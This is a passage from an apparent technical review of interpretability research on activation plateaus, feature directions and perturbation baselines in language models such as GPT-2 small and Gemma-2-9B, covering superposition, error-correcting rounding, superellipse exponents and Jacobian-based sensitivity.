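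The two scores can disagree. Suppose that along direction A the KL divergence stays at zero up to a length of 40 and then rises by 0.1 per unit, while along direction B it rises by 0.01 per unit from the start. At length 30, B looks more sensitive, with 0.3 against 0. With Heimersheim and Mendel's threshold of 0.5, A looks more sensitive, because it reaches the threshold at length 45 and B at length 50. With a threshold of 0.1, B looks more sensitive again. If two curves cross like this, no single number describes them, so it's better to show both curves.

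Choosing the threshold can also be difficult. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, based on the response to random directions. But sensitivities measured by KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70, so the least responsive directions never reached the threshold and the most responsive ones crossed it at tiny angles. They now set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. This guarantees a score for both directions, but angles from different pairs are no longer on a common scale.

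### The claim about real activations

Nobody knows the feature directions for certain, so Heimersheim and Mendel wanted a substitute that was easy to compute. They ran GPT-2 small on an unrelated text and took the direction from the original activation to the new one. They estimated that each activation has about 100 active features, so this direction should involve a couple of hundred, with the roughly half that come from the original text having a negative sign. For the baseline, they drew a random vector from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and took the direction from the original activation to that vector.

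Moving toward the real activation changed the output sooner than moving toward the random one, both along straight lines and under rotation. Other starting texts gave similar curves. The angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less cleanly than the curves suggested. The paper interpreted this as support for error correction, since a push concentrated on a few hundred features should carry some of them past their thresholds earlier than a push spread over thousands.

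They also tested whether a real direction was a local optimum, meaning more sensitive than its neighbours. They blended one real target with two random ones in varying proportions and measured the angle needed for each blend. The unblended real target needed the smallest angle. But the test covers only two ways of moving away from the direction in a 768-dimensional space, and they expected that other moves would increase the sensitivity, such as moving towards one of the single features that make up the direction.

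### Five directions

Lee and Heimersheim noticed that both directions in this comparison contain the original activation with a minus sign. To find out how much this mattered, they compared five kinds of direction at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, over about two million tokens. In the table, $x$ is the activation they perturbed, $y$ stands for real activations from other texts, and $r$ stands for random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. They rescaled every direction to length one.

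| Direction | Formula before rescaling | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | a random vector with equal variance in every direction | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | $r - x$ | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | no |
| Real difference | $y - x$ | yes |
| Real mixture | $y_1 - y_2$ | no |

The 2024 claim was a comparison between the real difference and the covariance-matched difference. The two mixtures are new. They have the same statistics as the differences they replace, but do not include the original activation.

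The effect of subtracting the original activation is easy to see from the formula for the push:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{y - x}{\|y - x\|} = (1 - s)\,x + s\,y, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{\|y - x\|}$$

The push adds some of $y$ and multiplies the original activation $x$ by $1 - s$. Two real activations at layer 6 are 81.59 apart on average, so a push of about 41 typically removes half of $x$. A push of 81.59 replaces $x$ completely, and the longest push in the experiment, 101, gives it a coefficient of about −0.24. If activations are sums of features, the push weakens every feature of the original text in the same proportion. With a mixture, the coefficient of $x$ stays at 1 whatever the length of the push.

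Losing the original activation makes a perturbation more disruptive. At equal lengths, both difference directions raised the KL divergence more than the corresponding mixtures, and the result was the same on 15 million tokens. Lee and Heimersheim connect this result to an earlier finding by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic that removing a feature disturbs a model much more than doubling it. In a longer forum write-up of the same experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) repeated the comparison at layer 2. The difference directions again raised KL divergence more, but the gap was minimal in L2 distance at layer 11, so its size depends on the measure.

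### Why the gap nearly vanished

With the difference directions, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the 2024 result that real targets have more effect than random ones, but with the mixtures the two had almost the same effect. They conclude that the subtracted activation probably influenced the original finding.

Subtracting the original activation probably matters because of what replaces it, since both difference directions include the subtraction and it can't by itself explain a difference between them. As $s$ grows, the target gradually replaces the original activation. With a real target, the path leads to the activation of another text, for which the model has a definite and usually different prediction, while with a random target it leads to a vector that belongs to no text. In a mixture, the original activation stays at full strength, so the path doesn't end at either kind of target.

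Lee suggests another reason: mixtures contain negative features. Subtracting $y_2$ pushes the features of that text below zero, but most of them were already inactive in the original text, and a negative amount of an inactive feature probably has no meaning in the model. In a difference direction, the features with a minus sign are active in the original, so reducing them is a meaningful change.

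For short pushes, the KL divergence is roughly $\alpha^2$ times a quadratic function of the direction. The average of a quadratic function over many directions depends only on their means, variances and covariances, and the two mixtures match in all of these, apart from small effects of rescaling. Their average KL divergences must therefore be nearly equal for short pushes, even if one kind of direction is made of features and the other is not. Only longer pushes could show a difference in the average, and the measured gap was small there too.

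After these results, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its findings on sensitive directions. He now thought the baseline might largely explain the difference between the two curves. In the note, he didn't withdraw the finding that real activations sit on plateaus, which came from comparing starting points rather than directions.

The correction may not cover rotations, because Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight pushes. A rotation uses only the part of a direction that is perpendicular to $x$. Since $x$ has no such part, rotating towards $y - x$ is the same as rotating towards $y$. Yet Heimersheim and Mendel had found that real targets were more effective under rotation too. This could still be because the circle passes through the direction of another real activation. Rotating towards the two kinds of mixture would remove this destination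 and show whether it explains the result.

Moving towards another real activation changes the output sooner than moving towards a random vector. But we would expect this if the path ends in another text's stable region, so it is weak evidence about whether the direction consists of features.

### Why isotropic noise is a weak baseline

The simplest baseline is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point any way in activation space. Real activations, however, vary much more along some axes than others.

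Take a space of two dimensions in which activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the standard deviations are 10 and 1. A typical covariance-matched vector is about (10, 1), which becomes (0.995, 0.100) at length one. A typical isotropic vector has equal components, so it becomes (0.707, 0.707). Now push an activation by a length of 10 along each:

| | Movement along axis 1 | Movement along axis 2 |
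|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | 9.95, or 1.0 standard deviations | 1.0, or 1.0 standard deviations |
| Isotropic | 7.07, or 0.7 standard deviations | 7.07, or 7.1 standard deviations |

If the later layers respond mainly to the first axis, where texts differ, then half of the isotropic push's squared length is wasted. On a measure that grows with the square of the movement, the covariance-matched push therefore has about twice the effect of the isotropic one. Much more is wasted in a large space. If ten of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions held nearly all the variance, an isotropic push would put only 1.3% of its squared length into them.

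Heimersheim and Mendel found isotropic directions much less sensitive than covariance-matched ones, and Lee and Heimersheim found the same with mixtures. GPT-2 small apparently makes little use of axes along which its activations hardly vary. If it did use the second axis, the result could have been the opposite, because a movement of seven standard deviations takes the activation far outside its usual range and would then have a large effect.

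An isotropic baseline is therefore easy to beat, because any direction computed from real activations tends to lie along the high-variance axes, whether or not it has a meaning. Every kind of SAE direction that Lee and Heimersheim tried had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture.

A covariance-matched baseline can also be too strict. If a model's most important features cause the high variance along some axes, the baseline will contain much of those features. A real mixture is also a weighted sum of features, if features are directions. A direction that is only as sensitive as either baseline may therefore still matter to the model. Isotropic noise is a reasonable baseline for testing whether the model uses a direction at all, while the matched baseline is better for testing whether the direction is special beyond its variance.

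### Changing the angle and changing the length

Equal lengths don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a perturbation of a given length can change an activation's direction, its length, or both. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) measured the two effects separately in the 24-layer model Pythia-410M. For a chosen distance $\delta$, they either multiplied the activation $h$ by $1 \pm \delta/\|h\|$, which changes only its length, or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction, which changes only its angle. They chose the angle so that both changes moved the activation by exactly $\delta$. The typical norm was between 15 and 25. At a norm of 20, a distance of 1 means a change in length of 5% or a rotation of 2.9°, and a distance of 10 means a change of 50% or a rotation of 29°.

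They measured how much the language modelling loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) rose on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Without a perturbation, the loss was 4.107.

| Distance moved | Rise in loss from changing length | Rise in loss from changing angle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
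| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

At the smallest distance, changing the angle did 42.9 times as much damage as changing the length. For the three largest distances together, the ratio was 1.69. By then there is little left to damage, so the lower ratio doesn't show that length becomes almost as important as angle. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 10.8. Rotations over a distance of 10 bring the loss to 11.2, which is worse than guessing. At the largest distance, 20, shrinking an activation of norm 15 reverses its direction, so this is no longer purely a change in length.

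The experiment also perturbs much more than the plateau experiments do, changing every token position at each layer from 8 to 15. This may be why a rotation of about 14° (a distance of 5) nearly doubles the loss here, while a single rotation of up to 40° hardly affected GPT-2 small.

### How much normalisation explains

Much of the ratio probably follows from the architecture. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Both give the same result for $x$ and for $1.05x$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of either lies on a fixed ellipsoid determined by the learned parameters, so the length of the input is lost. For small changes, *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the matrix of derivatives of RMSNorm in $D$ dimensions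 (without the learned scaling):

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of a perturbation that points along $x$, which changes only the activation's length. The factor in front reduces the effect of a given perturbation when the activation is longer.

A pure change in length therefore matters only because it changes the relative weight of the layers' updates in the residual stream, which shifts the direction of the sum. Suppose an activation has norm 20 and the next layer adds a perpendicular update of length 4. Lengthening the activation by 1 beforehand turns the sum by about 0.5°. Moving the activation the same distance by rotating it toward a direction perpendicular to both vectors turns the sum by about 2.8°, or 5.3 times as much. When the signs and directions of perturbations are random, linear effects on the loss average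 out, and for small shifts the average increase in loss grows with the square of the angle. The rotation would therefore increase the loss about 28 times as much, without any assumption about what the model stores in the angle or the length. The example ignores how later layers react, but a ratio in the tens is not surprising.

Results from other models show that normalisation can't be the whole explanation. At a distance of 2, Vardhan and Teja found a ratio of 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the ratio was 0.2, so changing the length did about five times as much damage as changing the direction. They suspect the type of normalisation, but RMSNorm also discards length. The fixed distance is another possible cause. If TinyLlama's activations are much shorter than Pythia's, a distance of 2 is a far larger relative change, and shortening a small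 enough activation by 2 would reverse its direction. Measuring distance as a fraction of each activation's norm would test this. It would also test whether the fixed distance explains the higher ratio in Pythia-1.4B, 56.8 at a distance of 2, which Vardhan and Teja tentatively read as a sign that direction matters more in larger models.

Sensitivity also depends on the task. On a test of subject–verb agreement, changing an activation's length by 5 cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotating it over the same distance cut accuracy only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure. But the correlation between length and depth is 0.142, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in length.

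Normalisation also helps explain why the difference directions had such large effects. Suppose two activations have equal norms, are perpendicular and share no common mean. Pushing one halfway to the other turns it by 45°, whereas a mixture of the same length turns it by only 35°. Over the full distance, the angles are 90° and 55°. Removing part of the original activation doesn't affect the next layer directly, but it makes whatever the push adds a larger share of the vector. Comparing pushes of equal length therefore favours directions that shorten the original activation.

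A claim about sensitivity should therefore report the angle of a perturbation as well as its length. None of this means that normalisation creates the plateaus, since Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, also found them in a version of GPT-2 Large without it.

### Controls for a claim about sensitivity

A convincing comparison uses perturbations that match in both length and angle. Rotating every activation by the same angle matches both. The comparison should also measure the effect in a second way, because the layer 2 results above looked different in KL divergence and in L2 distance.

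The baseline should match the candidate direction as closely as possible except in the property under test. For a direction computed from pairs of prompts, matching the covariance is not enough, because averaging many differences may itself produce an unusual direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore include averages over randomly paired activations. *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on steering vectors, keeps the original pairs but randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging. It also draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most.

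*SteerCheck* acknowledges that flipping signs can produce a direction that still resembles the original. If every pair differs by nearly the same vector, any signed average of the differences points nearly along that vector or its negative, unless the signs happen to cancel. Rescaling the average to length one restores most of the original direction. The control is then too similar to the candidate, so a real effect can look unremarkable.

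A direction may change the behaviour of interest only because it disrupts the model as a whole. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) controls for this by adjusting random directions until they change the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, measured by KL divergence. The steering vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while these random directions had effects near zero, as did random directions matched in norm and directions built from shuffled labels.

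| Control direction | What it shares with the candidate | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | size | any push of this size would do |
| Covariance-matched mixture | size, variances and covariances | the direction merely has high variance |
| Randomly paired or sign-flipped differences | size, data and method of construction | averaging differences produces such directions anyway |
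| Random, matched on unrelated prompts | amount of general disruption | the push upsets the model as a whole |

The number of control directions matters too. *How Far Can You Steer?* draws 20 random directions for each comparison and therefore treats its percentiles as descriptive, not as a significance test. A candidate no different from the random directions would still beat all 20 about once in 21 attempts, so a search through thousands of candidates would often produce such results by chance.

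Averages over texts can hide a lot of variation. Lee and Heimersheim report that the pattern was less clear in individual curves than in the mean. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B with isotropic noise, the easiest baseline to beat. The median advantage was clearly positive at every angle, but at some angles the concept direction had a larger effect than the noise on only about 63% of the prompts.

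## Whether sensitive directions are the model's own features

A direction that passes all these controls has an unusually large effect for its size, but that doesn't make it a feature. To get from sensitivity to features, one needs a reason to expect a model to treat its own features differently from other directions. Theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a network not only stores more features than it has dimensions but also calculates with them, offers one. The argument has four steps:

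1. A model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so their directions overlap.
2. This overlap causes interference between features.
3. A model that computes with such features over many layers must suppress the interference while passing on real activity.
4. The model should therefore respond more to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size split between two.

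In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the last step and found a small effect in the predicted direction. They call the mechanism feature-specific error correction.

### How large the interference is

Suppose a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random, the reading of an inactive feature varies around zero with a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes this at the start of its analysis.

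Heimersheim and Mendel roughly estimated that GPT-2 small has 20,000 features, of which 100 are active. In 768 dimensions, the typical interference would then be $\sqrt{100/768} \approx 0.36$. If the readings follow a normal distribution, more than 1,600 inactive features would read above 0.5, which is closer to "on" than "off". With the same features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the interference would be 0.16 and only about 14 inactive features would read that high. But a wider model probably also represents more features.

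Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a single layer needs to compute without error, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Their formula gives about 18,000 dimensions for 100 active features out of 20,000, even with the best threshold. The formula becomes exact only for very large networks, and no language model needs to compute all 200 million pairs. Still, interference on this scale is too large to neglect in a model of ordinary width.

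### Why a deep network would round its features

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a network could compute despite the interference. They assume that every feature is either on or off and that few are on at once. A feature $f_k$ counts as represented if some readout vector $r_k$ recovers its value to within a small error $\varepsilon$ on every input:

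$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

A more common definition requires only that a flat boundary separate the activations where the feature is on from those where it is off. This is provably too weak for computation, because an MLP layer may be unable to compute whether two such features are both on if the margin at the boundary is thin enough.

Their basic example is a layer that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are on. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, with output $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A smaller design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both on, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other active features occasionally change some of these outputs, but if few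 features are active, the average stays close to the right answer. This layer needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but every answer has a small error.

Errors can then build up from layer to layer. If each layer doubled them, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, and an inactive feature would read as active. Hänni and colleagues prevent this with an error-correcting layer after every computing layer. For each active feature, this layer writes +1 or −1 into a random set of neurons, and then every neuron rounds its value to the nearest integer with a staircase function. The step from 0 to 1 is

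$$\text{round}(x) = 3\left[\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\right]$$

Values below 1/3 become 0, values above 2/3 become 1, and the function is steep in between. For example, 0.2 becomes 0, 0.4 becomes 0.2, and 0.9 becomes 1. With such layers, a network of width $d$ can carry out very deep logical circuits of width roughly $d^{1.5}$. For Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, $d^{1.5}$ is about 215,000, though the theorem leaves out logarithmic factors.

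The fourth step of the argument follows from the staircase. A push of 0.45 along one inactive feature comes out as 0.35. Splitting the same push evenly between two perpendicular features puts 0.32 into each, which is below 1/3, so nothing comes out.

The construction proves that rounding is sufficient for deep computation in superposition, but not that every network must round. A model might use mostly shallow circuits, where errors pass through few layers and have little chance to grow, or it might work despite some errors. Rounding would also destroy any feature that comes in degrees, such as the size of a number. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real models may have such features, and that many features may not be sparse. They regard the plateaus in GPT-2 small as only weak evidence for error correction.

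### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

A hand-built network shows what weights can do, but training may produce a different solution. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a dispute over a small network from 2025. The network had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. A naive solution handles half of the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. The trained network did better, apparently by computing in superposition.

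Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. Because of the way the network's residual connection worked, training it was equivalent to training an ordinary MLP layer on

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of the other inputs into each target. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution. It had been exploiting the mixing.

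In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the training loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned the naive solution. With the fourth power of the error, it learned one that probably does compute in superposition. To see why the power matters, suppose the naive solution has an error of 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the others, while a shared solution has an error of 0.75 on all of them. The naive solution has the lower mean squared error (0.5 against 0.56), but the shared one has the lower mean fourth power (0.32 against 0.5). According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the network that learned to share gives each feature its own sparse pattern of neurons and recovers the feature with a linear readout.

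Language models aren't trained on either of these losses, so we can't infer from the dispute what they do. But it shows that a network with too few neurons won't automatically compute in superposition, so the third of the argument's four steps is the least certain.

### Comparing pure directions with their mixtures

The experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim starts with two candidate directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender. They remove the part of each that points along the activation, make the two perpendicular to each other, and mix them:

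$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi \; d_1 + \sin\varphi \; d_2$$

At $\varphi = 0°$ the mixture is pure $d_1$, at 90° it is pure $d_2$, and at 45° it contains equal amounts of both. For each mixing angle, the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ is the smallest rotation of the activation towards $d(\varphi)$ at which the median response over 30 prompts reaches the threshold for that pair.

Mixture baselines avoid much of the trouble with random baselines, because a mixture of wealth and gender contains only the two directions being tested. If one direction is more sensitive than the other, researchers can adjust for that.

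The analysis assumes that the response to a displacement $v$ of the activation has the form

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

Here $f_i$ are the privileged directions, $w_i$ is the sensitivity of each, and $F$ is some function that turns the sum into a response. The exponent $p$ determines how pushes along several directions combine. If only the two chosen directions contribute, the points at which the plateau breaks satisfy

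$$x^p + y^p = 1, \qquad x = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}\,\cos\varphi, \qquad y = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}\,\sin\varphi$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions. Dividing by their sines removes any difference in sensitivity between the two. The resulting curve is a superellipse. When $p = 2$ it is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and as $p$ grows it bulges outwards towards a square. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the best fit was $p = 2.40$, with the measured points about 1.2% away from the curve on average.

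To see how large an effect this is, take two directions with equal weight $w$. A pure push of length $r$ contributes $w r^p$. An even mixture of length $\rho$ puts $\rho/\sqrt{2}$ along each direction, so it contributes $2w(\rho/\sqrt{2})^p$. The two have the same effect when

$$\frac{\rho}{r} = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

The ratio is 1.00 at $p = 2$, where splitting a push makes no difference. It rises to about 1.05 at $p = 2.3$ and 1.12 at $p = 3$. It reaches 1.41 in the limit of large $p$, where only the larger of the two components counts. So if $p$ is 2.3 and a pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, an even mixture breaks it at about 31.5°.

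### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

When $p = 2$, the sum inside $F$ is the quadratic form $v^\top A v$, with $A = \sum_i w_i f_i f_i^\top$. $A$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the space has dimensions. The features affect the model's response only through $A$, however many there are, so the response can't be stronger along all of them than along the directions in between.

If three features in a plane point at 0°, 60° and 120°, all with weight 1, the sum for a push of length 1 along any of them is $1 + \frac14 + \frac14 = 1.5$. For a push of the same length halfway between two neighbours, it is $\frac34 + \frac34 + 0$, which is also 1.5. Every direction in the plane gives 1.5, so the features don't stand out. Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because mixtures of the heavily weighted features then have more effect than the lightly weighted features.

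An exponent above 2 removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that features stand out. In the same crowded plane with $p = 3$, the sum is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two, so the mixture has slightly more effect. Features stand out only if they are also close to perpendicular, as they can be in a space of thousands of dimensions.

An exponent above 2 also doesn't require superposition. A network with a separate neuron for every feature could apply a threshold to each one, and it would then also respond more strongly to pure directions than to mixtures. Showing that privileged directions outnumber dimensions in Gemma-2-9B would require finding more than 3,584 of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a few dozen directions of each kind, so their result provides little evidence about whether the model uses superposition, though it does bear on whether these directions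 are privileged.

### The measured exponents

Most of the measurements come from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts (such as tense, honesty and gender), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

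They also tested directions from an SAE and from MELBO, which optimises a direction to affect a later layer as much as possible. The controls were isotropic random directions, averages of differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, which are the axes along which activations vary most. The last column of the table gives the extra length that an even mixture needs, calculated from each mean exponent using the formula above.

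| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |

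The contrastive and SAE directions are clearly separate from the controls. The case for MELBO is weaker because its interval reaches down to 2.01 and overlaps all three control intervals. This is a little surprising, because MELBO looks for sensitive directions and the others don't. But the exponent measures only whether the pure directions are more sensitive than their mixtures, not how sensitive each direction is.

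Random differences are the most informative control because they are also averages of activation differences, like the contrastive directions, but come from paired texts with no concept in common. They show that averaging activation differences doesn't raise the exponent by itself.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It still held when the experimenters changed the layers, the response measure, the threshold or the source of the prompts, and when they added the perturbation instead of rotating. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. The reported variations cover only contrastive directions, so the comparison with controls comes from Gemma-2-9B alone.

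In another test, on 40 of the contrastive pairs, they gradually turned each direction towards a random one and fitted the exponent again. It fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0, so the contrastive directions are better than almost all the directions near them. There may still be better ones nearby that this test missed, because a random turn in thousands of dimensions is very unlikely to lead towards them.

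### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the test to a small network whose features are known. The network comes from Dmitry Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). Its input is a long vector in which each entry is a feature. Two entries are 1 and the rest are 0, with random noise added, and the network's task is to remove the noise. The hidden layer is much narrower than the input, so the network has to process the features in superposition.

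Vaintrob chose this task because it isolates how a network manages interference. Several of his other choices make the theory easier but the network less realistic. The hidden neurons apply $\tanh^3$, which almost erases small values and lets large ones through, turning 0.1 into 0.001 and 2 into 0.90. He also had to modify the loss because only two entries among thousands are active, so a network that always outputs zero can get a very low squared error.

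The version in the exponent study has 1,024 hidden neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Its connections are random, and the experimenters tuned only their sparsity, the input gain and the output scale. Vaintrob found that the large-scale pattern of the weights in trained versions also looked essentially random, so this version differs less from them than one might expect.

Pushes along pairs of inactive features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and the highest values came from the network with the most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, pushes along the single features left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, pushes along their even mixture at 4.70, and pushes along random directions at 5.93. The exponent again fell to 2 as the directions turned away from the features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6,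 similar to the exponents in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that their measured values are probably lower bounds, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features.

The exponents in language models may also be low because a push along two features has a small component along every other feature. In the toy model, the features are perpendicular where the push enters and overlap only in the hidden layer, so a push along two features has no component along the others, as the superellipse formula assumes. Suppose Gemma-2-9B had 100,000 equally important features in random directions and a true exponent of 3. The two features under test would contribute 1 to the formula's sum for a pure push and 0.71 for an even mixture, but all the others together would add about 0.74 to both. The mixture would then need to be only 6% longer than the pure push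 to have the same effect, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.4. If this happens, even perfectly aligned directions would give a low exponent.

The toy model confirms that the method detects error correction where it exists, but other mechanisms may also produce an exponent above 2.

### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

Two of the competing explanations of plateaus, general robustness and a return to a curved surface, also matter for the exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that their main result would survive if plateaus came from general robustness, since the model would still respond differently to the candidate directions than to the controls. They are right, but the result would no longer support the theory that motivated the test. If a direction can be privileged without being protected by error correction, we need another reason to infer that a privileged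 direction is a feature.

If the model instead returned activations to a curved surface, it would correct errors without using any fixed set of feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider this explanation broadly consistent with their observations. The random differences weaken it somewhat, because they also come from real activations but have an exponent near 2.

The exponent may also depend on where the rotation leads. The direction for French is the average difference between French sentences and their English translations, so rotating towards it leads to the region of activations for French text. Rotating towards the direction for Python leads to the region for Python code. A mixture of the two leads somewhere in between, where there is little real text. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, much of the apparent sensitivity of real directions vanished once the path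 no longer ended at another real activation, and the same could be true here. One could test this by comparing pairs whose mixture is common in real text, such as past tense and plural, with pairs whose mixture is rare. If the exponent depends on the destination, the common mixtures should have exponents closer to 2.

There is also a purely mathematical way to get a higher exponent. A quadratic response can include an interaction between the two directions, so that the boundary in rescaled coordinates is

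$$x^2 + y^2 + 2cxy = 1$$

If $c$ is −0.1, the two directions slightly counteract each other. Fitting a superellipse to this tilted ellipse gives an exponent of about 2.36, even though the response is quadratic. The two curves differ by no more than about 1%, so a good fit isn't enough to distinguish them. If $c$ is +0.1, the fitted exponent is about 1.76.

Interactions with random signs would mostly cancel over many pairs. The average of 1.76 and 2.36 is 2.06, which may be why the controls' exponents are slightly above 2. To explain the contrastive result, the interactions would have to be mostly negative. That is possible because contrastive directions have a fixed sign, such as from English to French, and the mixing angle runs only from 0° to 90°, so the experiment always adds the two directions. Repeating the measurement with one direction reversed would show which explanation is right.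 The reversal changes the sign of $c$, so an exponent caused by an interaction would drop below 2, while one caused by error correction should stay above it.

### A high exponent does not identify a feature

If features have exponents above 2 and other directions don't, one could search for features by maximising the exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, which they don't report in detail, and found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

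This fits with how the directions in the main experiment were chosen. The contrastive directions came from prompts that differ in a known concept, so they already had a meaning, and steering confirmed it. Pushing Gemma-2-9B along the wealth direction towards poverty made it continue "The other day I met someone who" with a person too poor to buy food, and adding the gender direction turned the person into a homeless woman. For directions selected this way, a high exponent is additional evidence that the model treats them as special, but many other directions apparently have high exponents too.

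Even the claim that a feature must have a high exponent depends on the theory, and it follows only for features that are either on or off and that the model protects by rounding. A feature that comes in degrees, or one that is active in nearly every text, may influence the output without any threshold and have an exponent of 2. The principal components could include features of this kind, so the model may use them despite their low exponent.

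## Measuring sensitivity with derivatives

A perturbation experiment tests one direction at a time, and there are far too many directions to test them all. The Jacobian, a single matrix of derivatives, gives the effect of every small push to an activation, and standard linear algebra can then rank the directions by sensitivity. But the ranking is only reliable for very small pushes, which have almost no effect on an activation plateau.

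### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Let $y = f(x)$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $x$ at the perturbation layer into a vector $y$ at the readout layer. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $x$, so its entry $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the readout changes with coordinate $j$ of the activation. For a small push $\delta$,

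$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

The term $J\delta$ is the first-order effect. Halving the push halves this term and cuts the error of the approximation to about a quarter.

To rank directions, one splits the matrix into its singular value decomposition:

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ of $J$ are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular directions at the readout. A small push along $v_i$ moves the readout along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ times the size of the push. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, give a short proof that the singular values rank the directions by their effect on the readout. For a unit vector $v$, the squared effect is $\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J v$, which is largest when $v$ is the top eigenvector of $J^\top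 J$, which is $v_1$. Then $v_2$ has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on.

Take a network with two coordinates at each end and

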